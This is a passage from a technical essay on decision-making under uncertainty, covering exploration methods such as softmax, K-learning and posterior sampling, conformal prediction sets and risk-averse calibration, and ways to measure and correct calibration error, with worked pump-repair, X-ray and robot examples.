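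In the pump example, repair is worth 60 and replacement 40 at both plants, so softmax gives them the same weights whether a plant has five records or 1,000. The weights don't reflect how much evidence there is, but they do change with the units of utility. With *β* set to 1, repair gets 55% if the staff count utility in hundreds, 88% if in tens, and almost 100% if in ones.

In O'Donoghue and colleagues' own example, one action always pays 1. Another pays either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the learner can find out which by trying it once. All the other actions pay slightly less than 1. With ten actions and *β* set to 1, the weights come out as follows:

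| Action | Reward | Chance of being best | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 50% | 11% |
| Unknown | +2 or −2 | 50% | 4% |
| The other eight together | just under 1 | 0% | 85% |

If there are more than a few rounds to play, the best plan is to try the unknown action immediately. Compared with always taking the best action, this loses nothing if the unknown action's reward is +2 and loses 3 if it is −2, so the expected regret is 1.5. Posterior sampling has an expected regret of 2 because it also tends to play safe for a round or so before trying the unknown action, which loses reward when that action gives +2. The regret of soft Q-learning, a standard softmax algorithm, grows at least in proportion to the number of actions, because each extra action takes probability away from the only one worth trying.

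O'Donoghue and colleagues propose to fix this with K-learning, which averages exp(*β* × value) over the posterior instead of applying the exponential to the average value. For the unknown action, this gives (e² + e⁻²)/2 = 3.8 instead of e⁰ = 1, so its weight rises from 4% to 13%. Expected regret is then at most 2.2, however many actions there are. In a harder test, a learner had to move right at every step across a grid to find the only reward. As the grid grew, posterior sampling and K-learning still found the reward, while soft Q-learning needed impractically many attempts.

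O'Donoghue and colleagues also acknowledge that softmax algorithms can perform extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty. Later work has put the missing uncertainty back into the inference framework. *EUBRL* (2025) adds a variable for the learner's uncertainty alongside the one for optimality. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) includes the learner's belief about each action's hidden value in the inference, which produces exploration without a separate bonus. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) compares inference objectives with and without an incentive to seek information. O'Donoghue and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to the common softmax formula, not to every use of inference to choose actions.

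Tarbouriech and colleagues accept the criticism and try to approximate the real probability of optimality, which is usually too hard to compute exactly. Their method, VAPOR, chooses how often to visit each state and action, a share *λ*, so as to maximize

Σ *λ* · (*r* + *σ*√(−2 log *λ*)),

where *r* is the expected reward and *σ* measures the learner's uncertainty about it. The second term rewards visits to places that the learner is unsure about. On small random grids, VAPOR's visits looked much like the average of 1,000 policies from posterior sampling. A simplified version with neural networks needed about half as much play as a standard agent to reach that agent's peak score on 57 Atari games.

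Tarbouriech and colleagues suggest that direct access to the probability could also help to enforce safety constraints. Their own chain example shows why VAPOR's figures need checking before they are used this way. VAPOR makes the first move to the right with 100% probability, although the chance that this move is optimal is 50%. This explores very well, since the learner reaches the end on its first attempt, but the 100% figure badly overstates how sure the learner should be.

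### Probabilities for whole policies

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, applies inference to whole policies, where a policy assigns one action to each state. A policy's weight is the exponential of its expected total reward. The probability of an action in a given state is the total probability of the policies that prescribe it there.

One benefit of Tolpin's method is that luck no longer distorts the weights. Inference with optimality variables takes the exponential of each possible reward before averaging, which favours gambles. Suppose one action always pays 5 and another pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both are worth 5 on average, but the gamble gets 99% of the weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes the same bias in sequential tasks, where assuming success makes favourable events look more likely than they are. Tolpin averages the rewards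 before taking the exponential, so each action in the example gets 50%.

His method also commits the learner to one plan, as posterior sampling does. In one of his examples, stopping gives a reward of 1. Waiting gives no reward and has a 50% chance of returning the learner to the same choice. The policy "always stop" has a value of 1 and "always wait" has a value of 0, so his method gives stopping a probability of 73%. A standard softmax method gives it only 55%, because a learner that waits may return to the choice, sample again and stop then.

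But Tolpin interprets the 73% as reflecting uncertainty about preferences, with a small difference in reward expressing a weak preference. It doesn't measure ignorance about the environment, which he assumes is known. Stopping is certainly better here if the rewards are right. His method's results also depend heavily on the scale of the rewards. In blackjack, where the best strategy is known and loses 0.06 per game on average, his method's policies lost 0.19 per game with the original rewards and 0.12 when he multiplied the rewards by 100.

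Dividing the rewards by five raised the success rate on one version of a driving task with flat tyres from 47% to 57%, even though larger rewards should concentrate the probability on the best policies. Tolpin attributes the poor results with the original rewards to a very sharply peaked posterior. The spread of his policies may therefore partly reflect how well the algorithm handles such a peak. His work makes clear that the uncertainty should be about a complete plan, but a model would still need a posterior over environments to express doubt about the facts.

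### Random behaviour and honest doubt

How often a learner takes an action is therefore a poor guide to how sure it is. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' example, the unknown action has a 50% chance of being best, but learners with these same beliefs would try it in the first round at very different rates:

| Learner | Chance of trying the unknown action first |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% |
| Softmax, *β* = 1 | 4% |
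| K-learning, *β* = 1 | 13% |
| Posterior sampling | 50% |
| Best plan for many rounds | 100% |

How often a learner chooses each action matches its real doubt only under posterior sampling. The best plan is not random, even though it is as likely to pick the wrong action as the right one. The same caution applies to scores that infer a robot's doubt from how much its sampled actions disagree.

*Utilizing Maximum Mean Discrepancy Barycenter for Propagating the Uncertainty of Value Functions* (Roy and Das, 2024) describes a learner that stores a posterior for the long-run value of each action in each state, without modelling the environment. The learner can use this posterior to choose the action with the highest mean, choose the one with the highest plausible value, or weight each action by its probability of being best. Because the posterior is separate from the rule for choosing actions,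 a system built this way could act on the means and still report each action's probability of being best.

Even an exact probability can mislead if it depends on a condition the user doesn't know about. After one move along the chain, Tarbouriech and colleagues' policy continues to the right with 100% probability, but this is calculated on the assumption that the best actions led there. The learner has discovered nothing about the final reward, so a supervisor who asks whether it should go on ought to be told there is still a 50% chance that it should turn back.

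Exploration also has no purpose once a system can't learn any more. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) draws possible environments from a posterior but still scores a policy by its average return over those draws. For the plant with five records, repair averages 60 and replacement 40. Posterior sampling would replace one pump in three and lose 20 each time. It would learn nothing from those replacements unless somebody opened the scrapped pumps, because replacement is worth 40 whatever the fault was. Repair reveals the fault, so the greedy learner here learns more than posterior sampling as well as earning more.

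## Acting on a set of possibilities when probabilities cannot be trusted

A posterior is only as good as the prior and the model behind it, and many systems don't have a posterior at all. A neural network's scores for its answers look like probabilities, but nothing in the calculation makes them match how often the answers are right. Such a system can instead use a prediction set, a set of possible states that contains the true one with a stated probability, called its coverage. A set with 90% coverage leaves out the true state at most one time in ten.

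### Building a set from held-out cases

Conformal prediction can turn any model's scores into prediction sets, even if the scores are poor. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, which needs cases with known true states that the model did not train on. Each case gets a "non-conformity" score, which is high when the model gave the true state little weight. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true state. With *n* cases and a target coverage of 1 − *α*, the modeller sorts the non-conformity scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. The set for a new case includes every state whose non-conformity score would be no higher than the threshold.

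Suppose the staff have opened 99 pumps with the same readings as the current one, and found 80 minor faults and 19 major ones. The model gave each pump an 80% chance of a minor fault, so the minor faults score 0.2 and the major ones 0.8. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th score, which is 0.8, so the set includes both faults. For 80% coverage, it is the 80th score, which is 0.2, so the set contains only "minor". If the model had given each pump a 99% chance of a minor fault, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.99, but the sets would not have changed.

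The method assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new pump's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it falls within the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. If the plant changes its supplier and major faults become more common, the old pumps no longer represent the new ones and the guarantee doesn't hold. Some later methods give more weight to relevant old cases, or adjust the threshold when the sets fail to contain the true answer.

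### Choosing the best worst case

A cautious chooser can find each action's worst result within the set *C* and take the action whose worst result is best. This is the max-min rule:

*a* = arg max*ₐ* min*ₛ* *u(s, a)*, with *s* restricted to *C*.

| Coverage | Faults in the set | Worst result of repair | Worst result of replacement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | minor, major | −100 | 40 | Replace |
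| 80% | minor | 100 | 40 | Repair |

Simeone proves that the set's coverage guarantee also applies to the action's result. Let *v* be the chosen action's worst result across the states in the set. If the set contains the true state, the action earns at least *v*. The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − *α*, so the action earns at least *v* with at least that probability.

At 80% coverage, repair is guaranteed to be worth 100 with 80% probability, but there is no guarantee for the other 20% of pumps. At 90% coverage, the best guarantee is only 40, from replacement. Repair is still worth 60 on average, so requiring the higher coverage lowers the average value by 20 per pump. The choice of action depends on the required coverage, and conformal prediction does not provide a way to set it.

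### Why sets are enough for a risk-averse chooser

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that one kind of risk-averse chooser loses nothing by relying on a set of possibilities, even though the set doesn't record which of its members are likely. This chooser wants an action for each case and a promised level of utility to go with it. The action must deliver at least the promised utility in a share 1 − *α* of cases, and subject to that, the chooser wants the promises to be as high as possible on average. In finance, the utility that an action reaches with a given probability is called its value at risk.

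If such a chooser knows only that the sets have coverage 1 − *α*, and *α* is below one half, the max-min rule does best against the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage. Even a chooser who knew the whole distribution could do no better than max-min with well-designed sets. Take the best possible policy and the result promised under it in each case. For each case, form the set of all states in which the recommended action does at least as well as promised. These sets have the required coverage because the promised results are achieved that often, and the recommended action's worst result within each set is at least what was promised.

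A state in which the chosen action does well can therefore be included without lowering the promise, however improbable the state is, so the best set may not be the smallest one or the one with the most likely states. The designer can also give some cases more coverage than others, as long as the average coverage meets the target. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), uses a model's estimated probabilities to design the sets, then adjusts a single number on held-out cases to reach the target coverage. A poor model leads to low promises, but the guarantee still holds if the cases are exchangeable.

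One experiment tested RAC on chest X-rays showing normal lungs, pneumonia, COVID-19 or another lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, prescribe antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. A policy that used calibrated probabilities to maximize expected utility had the highest average utility, but it recommended doing nothing for over 60% of the COVID-19 patients. With *α* set to 0.02, RAC reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that the user would rate 1 or 2 out of 5, but its average utility was 15% lower.

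The X-ray result depends on utilities that penalize a missed case of COVID-19 only mildly. Doing nothing is worth 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while more tests are worth 4 and 8, respectively. If those are the only two possibilities, doing nothing has the higher expected utility when the patient is more than about 57% likely to be healthy. If missing a case were worth −100, that threshold would rise to about 95%. Claxton and colleagues' advice to include the dread of disaster in the utilities would therefore have prevented many of the same mistakes. RAC is more useful when nobody can settle on the utilities or when the probabilities are unreliable.

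### A guarantee for each recommended action

RAC's guarantee is an average over all the cases it handles, so it can hold even when one action nearly always fails. Suppose a model recommends 90 replacements, each with a promised payoff of 40, and ten repairs, each with a promised payoff of 100. If every replacement delivers 40 and every repair fails, the system still meets the promised payoff in 90% of cases. But a manager who approved repairs because the system was "90% reliable" would be wrong every time.

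Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold separately for each action:

*P*(utility ≥ promise | the model recommends *a*) ≥ 1 − *α*, for every action *a*.

This is harder to achieve because the sets determine which cases receive each recommendation. Enlarging the set for one pump may change its recommendation from repair to replacement and so remove it from the group of repairs whose coverage the modeller is trying to correct. The new algorithm gives each action its own threshold and solves for all the thresholds together. Zhu and colleagues prove that it achieves the required coverage for each action if the cases are exchangeable.

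The earlier equivalence holds only in part under the new requirement. Sets with the right coverage for each action always produce a policy that satisfies it, but the best such policy may not come from any collection of sets. Zhu and colleagues describe a specialized action that is excellent for a few easy cases and poor elsewhere. A policy that can choose when to use the action could reserve it for the easy cases, whereas the set-based method may choose a safe default for some of those cases.

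They repeated the X-ray experiment with *α* at 0.05. The policies recommended the four actions at these rates:

| Policy | Do nothing | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | 44% | 2% | 0% | 54% |
| RAC | 31% | 1% | 0% | 68% |
| Guarantee for each action | 5% | 1% | 3% | 91% |

The new method made critical errors in 0.35% of cases, compared with 4.0% for RAC. On the film data, it also made far fewer critical errors than the other methods, and its average utility stayed within 5% of RAC's.

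Zhu and colleagues argue that the method's added safety doesn't come merely from being more conservative, since the average set grew only from 3.25 diagnoses to 3.37. But with only four possible diagnoses, both methods ruled out very little, and the new one sent nine patients in ten for more tests. A hospital would have to decide whether it could afford that many tests.

Coverage also fell short of the 95% target in one test, where the researchers made one action rare in the held-out data. Coverage for that action was about 93% with the new method and 87% with RAC. This may be because the proof assumes that the algorithm finds the exact minimum of a function, while the experiments only approached it in a few hundred steps.

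### Losses outside the set

The max-min rule ignores every state outside the set. In the earlier plant example, 95% of the faults were minor, but repairing a major one flooded the building, at a utility of −900. A set with 90% coverage would contain only "minor", so the rule would choose repair even if the flood were a thousand times worse.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this by minimizing the expected loss under the worst distribution that fits the set's coverage. That distribution puts probability *α* on the worst state outside the set, if it is worse than everything inside. An action's score is then

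worst loss inside + *α* × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. At the plant that could flood, repair is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0 on this reckoning, so replacement wins with 40. If the staff could trust the figure of 95%, they would know that repair was worth 50. The rule is more cautious because it relies only on the 90% that the set guarantees.

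Wang and Dobriban report that their method made fewer critical mistakes than max-min in medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks, especially when errors outside the set were serious. Their derivation assumes that coverage holds for each kind of case. Conformal prediction can't generally ensure this, so the argument for using the method with ordinary conformal sets depends on those experiments.

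In the cases so far, the unknown state does not depend on the chooser's action, but a patient's outcome depends on the therapy. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives each action its own set of possible outcomes and examines what guarantee would justify choosing the action with the best worst case. Coverage of 90% for each action is not always enough. With ten therapies whose sets miss independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one set is wrong, and the rule tends to select an action whose set is wrongly optimistic. This is the same selection bias that Russo and Zou described for striking results.

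### Ranges of probability

Wang and Dobriban's rule is based on the worst distribution instead of the worst state. Simeone uses the term credal set for a set of distributions plausible given the data. A chooser can calculate each action's expected utility under every distribution in the set and pick the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. This rule is called maximin expected utility.

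This rule recommends different actions for the two plants that expected utility treated alike. If the share of minor faults is *p*, repair is worth 200*p* − 100. Staff at the plant with five records might consider any share from 60% to 90% plausible, so repair could be worth as little as 20 and they should replace the pump. Staff at the plant with 1,000 records might narrow the range to between 77% and 83%, which makes repair worth at least 54 and the better choice. The range of probabilities protects only against ignorance of the share, whereas a prediction set with 90% coverage also protects against chance. Staff at both plants would replace the pump if they used such a set, because the next fault may be major however many records they have.

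A wide range of probabilities makes the chooser very cautious, but a narrow one may leave out the true probability. The "confidence approach" sets the width according to the importance of the decision. In *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg explain it with an even-money bet of £50 on a dancer in a contest. The bettor's best guess is a 42% chance of winning, but she has little confidence in that exact figure. She has medium confidence that the chance is between 30% and 50%, and high confidence that it is between 20% and 80%.

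She then decides how much confidence a bet of this importance requires, given how cautious she is. If she requires medium confidence, she uses the range from 30% to 50%. The bet loses £20 on average at the lower end and breaks even at the upper end, so she declines it. Confidence in a range depends on the evidence for it. A regular at dance contests and a newcomer might both estimate 30% to 50%, but only the regular could justify high confidence in that range.

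Roussos and colleagues developed the method with insurers, who have to set prices when models of hurricanes disagree. In their simplified example, a policy pays £100,000 if a hurricane strikes, and holding the necessary capital costs £5,000 a year. Ten models give probabilities between 0.61% and 0.92%:

| How the insurer chooses a probability | Probability | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the models | 0.72% | £5,720 |
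| Average doubled "for safety" | 1.44% | £6,440 |
| Top of the medium-confidence range | 0.76% | £5,760 |
| Top of the high-confidence range | 0.91% | £5,910 |

They suppose this insurer demands only medium confidence, which gives a price of £5,760. The averaged price does not show how much the models disagree, and the doubling is arbitrary.

A defender of expected utility would reply that the utilities already reflect how important a decision is. Multiplying every utility by a thousand doesn't change which action has the highest expected value, but it can change the choice under the confidence approach, because higher stakes may call for a wider range. Roussos and colleagues argue that people do decide this way, and that nobody should ignore the worst case in a matter of life and death. But the fact that people commonly decide this way doesn't prove that they should. The method also requires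 judgements about where medium confidence ends and high confidence begins. It makes clear who is responsible for each judgement, since shareholders can set the level of caution and scientists can set the ranges.

### Sets of candidate actions

A set can also contain actions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that take spoken or written instructions. For example, someone might tell a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probabilities it gives to the five answer letters serve as scores. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 example scenarios, removes the options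 with low scores. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among those remaining.

If the person always answers correctly, the robot can then fail only when the set leaves out the right option. The share of tasks it completes is therefore at least the coverage, with 99% confidence that the calibration scenarios were not misleading. In tasks with several steps, what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences. They score each sequence by the lowest confidence given to the right option at any step, and apply the resulting threshold at every step. They report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

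The guarantee covers the robot and its helper together, so it has the same weakness as RAC's average. Suppose the target is 85%, and the robot asks for help with 80 of 100 tasks and gets all 80 right. It could fail 15 of the 20 tasks it does alone and still meet the target. Like any fixed confidence threshold, KnowNo's rule also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be or how disruptive it would be to interrupt someone.

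Later systems apply the idea to robots that evaluate their options by sight. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a robot predicts the results of several possible actions and describes them in words, and a vision-language model evaluates which are suitable. Conformal prediction then turns these evaluations into a set that contains a correct action with a chosen probability. The scoring penalizes leaving out any suitable option. *CPNav* (2026) builds calibrated sets of movements for a robot searching for an object in an unfamiliar place. Earlier navigation systems used uncertainty mainly to decide when to stop searching and gave no statistical guarantee for individual movements.

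### What a person can do with a set

KnowNo's helper has an easy job because she gave the instruction and knows which bowl she meant, but a doctor who receives a set of possible diagnoses doesn't know which is true. Hullman and colleagues consider a doctor who uses a model to help diagnose skin conditions from patients' photographs. A short list could remind her of a possibility she would otherwise overlook. But a list containing psoriasis and melanoma doesn't show how likely each one is, so she needs another way to choose between them. Kiyani and colleagues' max-min rule is one way, but Hullman and colleagues doubt that it suits every use. In the pump example, a set containing both faults is compatible with a 50% chance of a minor fault, which makes replacement better on average, and with an 85% chance, which makes repair better.

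People also tend to misread the coverage. A 90% figure is an average over many patients and many draws of the held-out cases, but a doctor may take it to mean that this patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. Coverage could be 98% for patients with common conditions and 60% for those with rare ones. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual without assumptions about the distribution, but some can guarantee it for groups the modeller specifies in advance, given more data. Hullman and colleagues found that even published applications sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

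Experts are usually there because they know something the model doesn't. A doctor who learns that a mole has changed shape could raise the model's probability of melanoma. If the model gives her only a set of possible diagnoses, she can add or remove one, but the stated coverage no longer applies to the edited set, and she can't tell from the set how much weight to give the new fact. Calibrated probabilities would be more useful to her, though Hullman and colleagues warn that making them reliable for many diagnoses and overlapping groups of patients can require an impractical amount of data.

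## Making stated confidence match results

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, someone choosing an action with no other information can do no better than to treat them as true. The proof is short, and it also shows that calibration guarantees little.

### Why calibrated predictions are safe to act on

Suppose a model reports a probability of a minor fault for every pump that passes through the plant in a year, and we sort the pumps into piles by that number, with all the 80% pumps in one pile and all the 60% pumps in another. Staff who see only the number can't tell the pumps in a pile apart, so any policy they follow has to treat the whole pile alike.

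Calibration means that 80% of the pumps in the first pile have minor faults. If the staff repair every pump in the pile, the average result is 60, the same figure they would calculate from the stated 80%. The calculated and actual averages also match for every other action and pile, so the action with the best calculated average for a pile gives the best results there. No policy does better overall than taking that action in every pile. Choosing at random within a pile doesn't help, because it mixes the best result with worse ones.

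*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides this result into two guarantees. "No regrets" means that no other way of using the predictions would have done better on average. "No surprises" means that the average result is the one the chooser expected. Both hold for any utilities, so people with different stakes can use the same forecast. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), carrying an umbrella on a dry day lowers utility by 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one lowers it by 0.9. The walker should take the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 10%, and this threshold is right for any calibrated forecast, even a crude one. Conversely, for any uncalibrated forecast, there are some utilities for which a chooser would do better by reinterpreting its numbers.

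The second guarantee is useful when results arrive late or never. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives the example of a bank deciding how risky a borrower to accept. With calibrated default probabilities, the bank can estimate the profit from each possible cut-off before any borrower has defaulted.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees the best use of a calibrated model's numbers, even if those numbers are uninformative. Acting on the calibrated model that ignores the sensors and reports 80% for every pump is worth 60 per pump. Another calibrated model might report 100% for half the pumps and 60% for the rest. The staff would then repair the first half and replace the second, for an average of 70. If they always knew the fault, they would average 88.

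Both guarantees also hold only on average. Suppose three quarters of the pumps with a reported 80% are new and the rest are old, and that 90% of the new pumps have minor faults but only 50% of the old ones do. Overall, 80% have minor faults, so the model is calibrated. Yet repairing the old pumps is worth nothing on average, and replacing them would be worth 40. Gopalan and Hu discuss the same problem for patients with an unusual medical history, who are too few to affect a model's overall calibration much. One remedy is multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be right within each of many groups that the modeller specifies. The available data and computing power limit the number of groups.

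Even multicalibration gives no guarantee for any single pump. Gopalan and Hu point out that one calibrated forecaster may put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30%. Both can be right on average because they group the days differently.

The theorem requires that the chooser see only the prediction, which excludes most experts because they usually know something else about the case. Jessica Hullman argued in a 2024 blog post that this condition makes the theorem close to a tautology. Suppose a mechanic hears a knocking sound in a quarter of the pumps with a reported 80%, and 60% of those pumps have major faults. Among the pumps that don't knock, 93% of the faults are minor. Replacing the pumps that knock and repairing the others is worth 75 on average, compared with 60 for following the model. The mechanic could work this out only from a record of how often knocking pumps with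 that score had major faults, which the model's calibration doesn't provide. Hullman adds that a doctor may have to justify a particular decision in court, and good average results across many patients would not settle whether the doctor was negligent.

### When a calibration error matters

Repair is better than replacement only when the chance of a minor fault is above 70%. An error in the reported probability therefore affects the choice only if it puts the report on the wrong side of 70%:

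| Reported chance of a minor fault | True share | Choice | Value of repair | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | Repair | 50 | 0 |
| 80% | 65% | Repair | 30 | 10 |
| 99% | 75% | Repair | 50 | 0 |
| 71% | 69% | Repair | 38 | 2 |
| 60% | 80% | Replace | 60 | 20 |

The two-point error in the fourth row costs more than the 24-point error in the third, which costs nothing. The first row also shows that one guarantee can hold while the other fails. The staff choose correctly, so they have nothing to regret, but they expected 60 per repair and got 50, so a plant that had based its budget on the model would run short.

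Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between reported probability and observed frequency, does not depend on the decision the reports are used for. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, imagine a forecaster who reports a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the others, when it actually rains on 20% and 80% of those days. The ECE is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing from this error, because each report is on the same side of 50% as the true frequency. If these were reports about pumps, the 60% report would lead the staff to replace pumps they should repair, as in the last row of the table.

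Other measures can make a harmful forecast look almost perfect. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecast that reports a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the others, when it always does. Its "distance to calibration", which measures how far the reports would have to move to become calibrated, is only 0.01 percentage points, because reporting 50% every day would be calibrated. Yet a walker who takes an umbrella when the reported chance is above 50% would carry it on every dry day and no wet ones. Researchers often prefer such smooth measures because a tiny change in a model's output can't change them much, but the same tiny change can reverse a choice that depends on a threshold.

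### Correcting the numbers from past results

Given a record of reports and results, a modeller can correct the reports without retraining the model. Suppose the staff have 100 past pumps, 20 at each of five reported probabilities:

| Reported | Observed share of minor faults | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 45% |
| 65% | 65% | 60% |
| 75% | 55% | 60% |
| 85% | 80% | 80% |
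| 95% | 90% | 90% |

Isotonic regression finds the correction that best fits the record without giving a higher reported confidence a lower corrected value. The usual algorithm starts from the observed shares and merges neighbours that are in the wrong order. Here it merges 65% and 55% into 60%. After this correction, the staff should replace the pumps with a reported confidence of 75%, which they had been repairing.

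Binning sorts the past reports into equal-sized groups and replaces each report with its group's observed share, so it would leave the 65% and the 55% as they are. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, so a short record can be enough to fit it, but the curve can't follow irregular errors.

These methods work best for a single probability. With seven possible skin conditions, a forecast is a list of seven probabilities. Even if the model rounded each to the nearest 10%, there would be 8,008 possible lists. Full calibration would require that, among the cases given any particular list, each condition occurs as often as that list predicts. Modellers therefore tend to use weaker requirements, such as checking only the probability of the most likely condition.

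Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) show in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that that weaker requirement is enough for someone who either names the most likely condition or says "I don't know" for a fixed penalty, when every wrong diagnosis is equally bad. A hospital that considers a missed melanoma worse than an unnecessary treatment needs a stronger one.

Their alternative, decision calibration, starts from the choices people will make. Take a class of utility functions *u*, and the decision rules *δ* that would be best for some function in the class if the predictions were true. For a prediction *p*, let *ŝ* be a state drawn at random from *p*, and let *s* be the true state. The predictions are decision-calibrated for the class if, for every *u* and *δ* with the same list of actions,

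average of *u(ŝ, δ(p))* = average of *u(s, δ(p))*.

The chooser can calculate the left side before seeing any results, and the right side is what she will get. Both earlier guarantees follow, though only for choosers in the class and only against rules in the class. First, she gets the result she calculated for her own rule. Second, no other rule would have done better, because she calculated the other rules' results correctly too and none was better than her own.

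This is much easier to achieve when every chooser has a small number of actions, *K*. A hospital that either treats or does not treat divides all possible forecasts into two regions, one for each action. Its calculations will be right if the average forecast within each region matches the actual frequencies, even if individual forecasts are inaccurate. A hospital with other utilities would draw the boundary elsewhere, so the condition has to hold for every boundary that some utility function could produce. This amounts to ordinary calibration when there are only two possible states, as with the pump, but is easier to achieve than ordinary calibration when there are many.

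Zhao and colleagues' recalibration algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Search for the division of the forecasts into *K* regions where the average errors are largest.
2. In each region, measure the average gap between what happened and what the model predicted.
3. Add that gap to every forecast in the region.

Suppose the pumps recommended for repair have an average reported probability of 85%, but only 75% of them have minor faults. The algorithm subtracts ten points from each of those reports. A pump at 78% drops to 68% and moves into the replacement region, which changes the averages, so the algorithm checks again. It stops when no division has a total error above a chosen tolerance *ε*, which takes at most a constant times *K*/*ε*² rounds. The data it needs grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, whereas the data needed for full calibration can grow exponentially with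 the number of states. Apart from sampling error, the forecasts' squared error never increases, so the algorithm can't pass the check by reporting the overall average for every pump.

The researchers tested this on skin-lesion images with a neural network that was about 90% accurate. They imagined a hospital that would suffer a large loss if it left a malignant lesion untreated and a moderate one if it treated a harmless lesion. Before recalibration, the hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the network's probabilities implied. Afterwards, the actual and expected losses almost matched. The researchers also generated 500 random loss functions with three actions each, and about five rounds of correction were enough to reduce both the average and the worst gap between expected and actual loss.

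Losses fell only slightly, so the main gain was in "no surprises". On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the method still helped with 1,000 categories, but less, and it was more likely to overfit, even with 40,000 images for recalibration. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can rely on the guarantee for its patients as a group but must not offer it to individual patients.

### The most that miscalibration could cost

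Zhao and colleagues' method needs a limit on the number of actions, but Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss (CDL) does not. For a single decision problem, they calculate how much the average payoff would rise if someone replaced each reported probability with the frequency observed when it was reported. CDL is the largest such rise over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. The pump's utilities span 200, so a loss of 10 per pump would be 0.05 on this scale. If CDL is small, miscalibration can't lower any chooser's average payoff by much, whatever the payoffs.

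For forecasts of a yes-or-no event, CDL is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.1 allows a CDL anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. Hu and Wu explain why it is often near the low end. If there are 10,000 forecasts, 100 at each whole percentage, and all are wrong by ten points, the ECE is 0.1. But a chooser whose threshold is 50% is affected only by forecasts between about 40% and 60%, and those near the edges of that range cause very little loss. With a payoff of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, the average loss is at most about 0.02. Choosers with other thresholds are likewise affected only by the forecasts near their own threshold.

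In a classic forecasting problem, a forecaster states a chance of rain on each of *T* days. An opponent who knows the forecaster's method chooses the weather to make the forecasts look as bad as possible. A forecaster who never randomizes cannot stay calibrated, because the opponent can make it rain whenever the stated chance is 50% or less and keep it dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can bring the expected calibration error (ECE) towards zero at a rate of *T*^(−1/3). Later work proved that no method can make it fall faster than *T*^(−0.472).

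Hu and Wu found a method whose expected CDL is at most a constant times (log *T*)/√*T*. Since √*T* is *T*^0.5, this eventually falls faster than ECE can. Hartline and colleagues report that the limit for ECE has since tightened to *T*^(−0.456), which widens the difference. The practical gain is hard to judge because these rates leave out constants. If the constants were equal, the log *T* would outweigh the small difference in exponents for any number of forecasts anyone could make. Still, the result shows that a forecaster can protect every chooser without achieving the lowest possible ECE.

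Hullman doubts that such methods help much with real decisions. In this setting, a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run against an opponent by adding noise to the forecasts, without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather. She describes this as "clever posthoc error accounting".

### Which guarantees a finite record can support

A plant that buys a model would want to estimate its CDL from a record of past pumps. Gopalan and colleagues show that no finite record is enough in general, even for a rough estimate. If a model reports its confidence to many decimal places, each number may occur only once. One pump reported at 80.13172% isn't enough to tell how often that exact report is right, and some complicated reinterpretation of the decimals might greatly improve the staff's choices.

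They therefore count only reinterpretations from a specified family, and their version of CDL measures how much a chooser could gain from the best correction in that family. The amount of data needed to measure this gain depends on how complicated a pattern the family can produce when someone applies a threshold to the corrected numbers. Requiring smooth corrections, in which the corrected value never changes faster than the report, is not enough. Smooth corrections can still cross a threshold any number of times, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite record can measure the possible gain from them.

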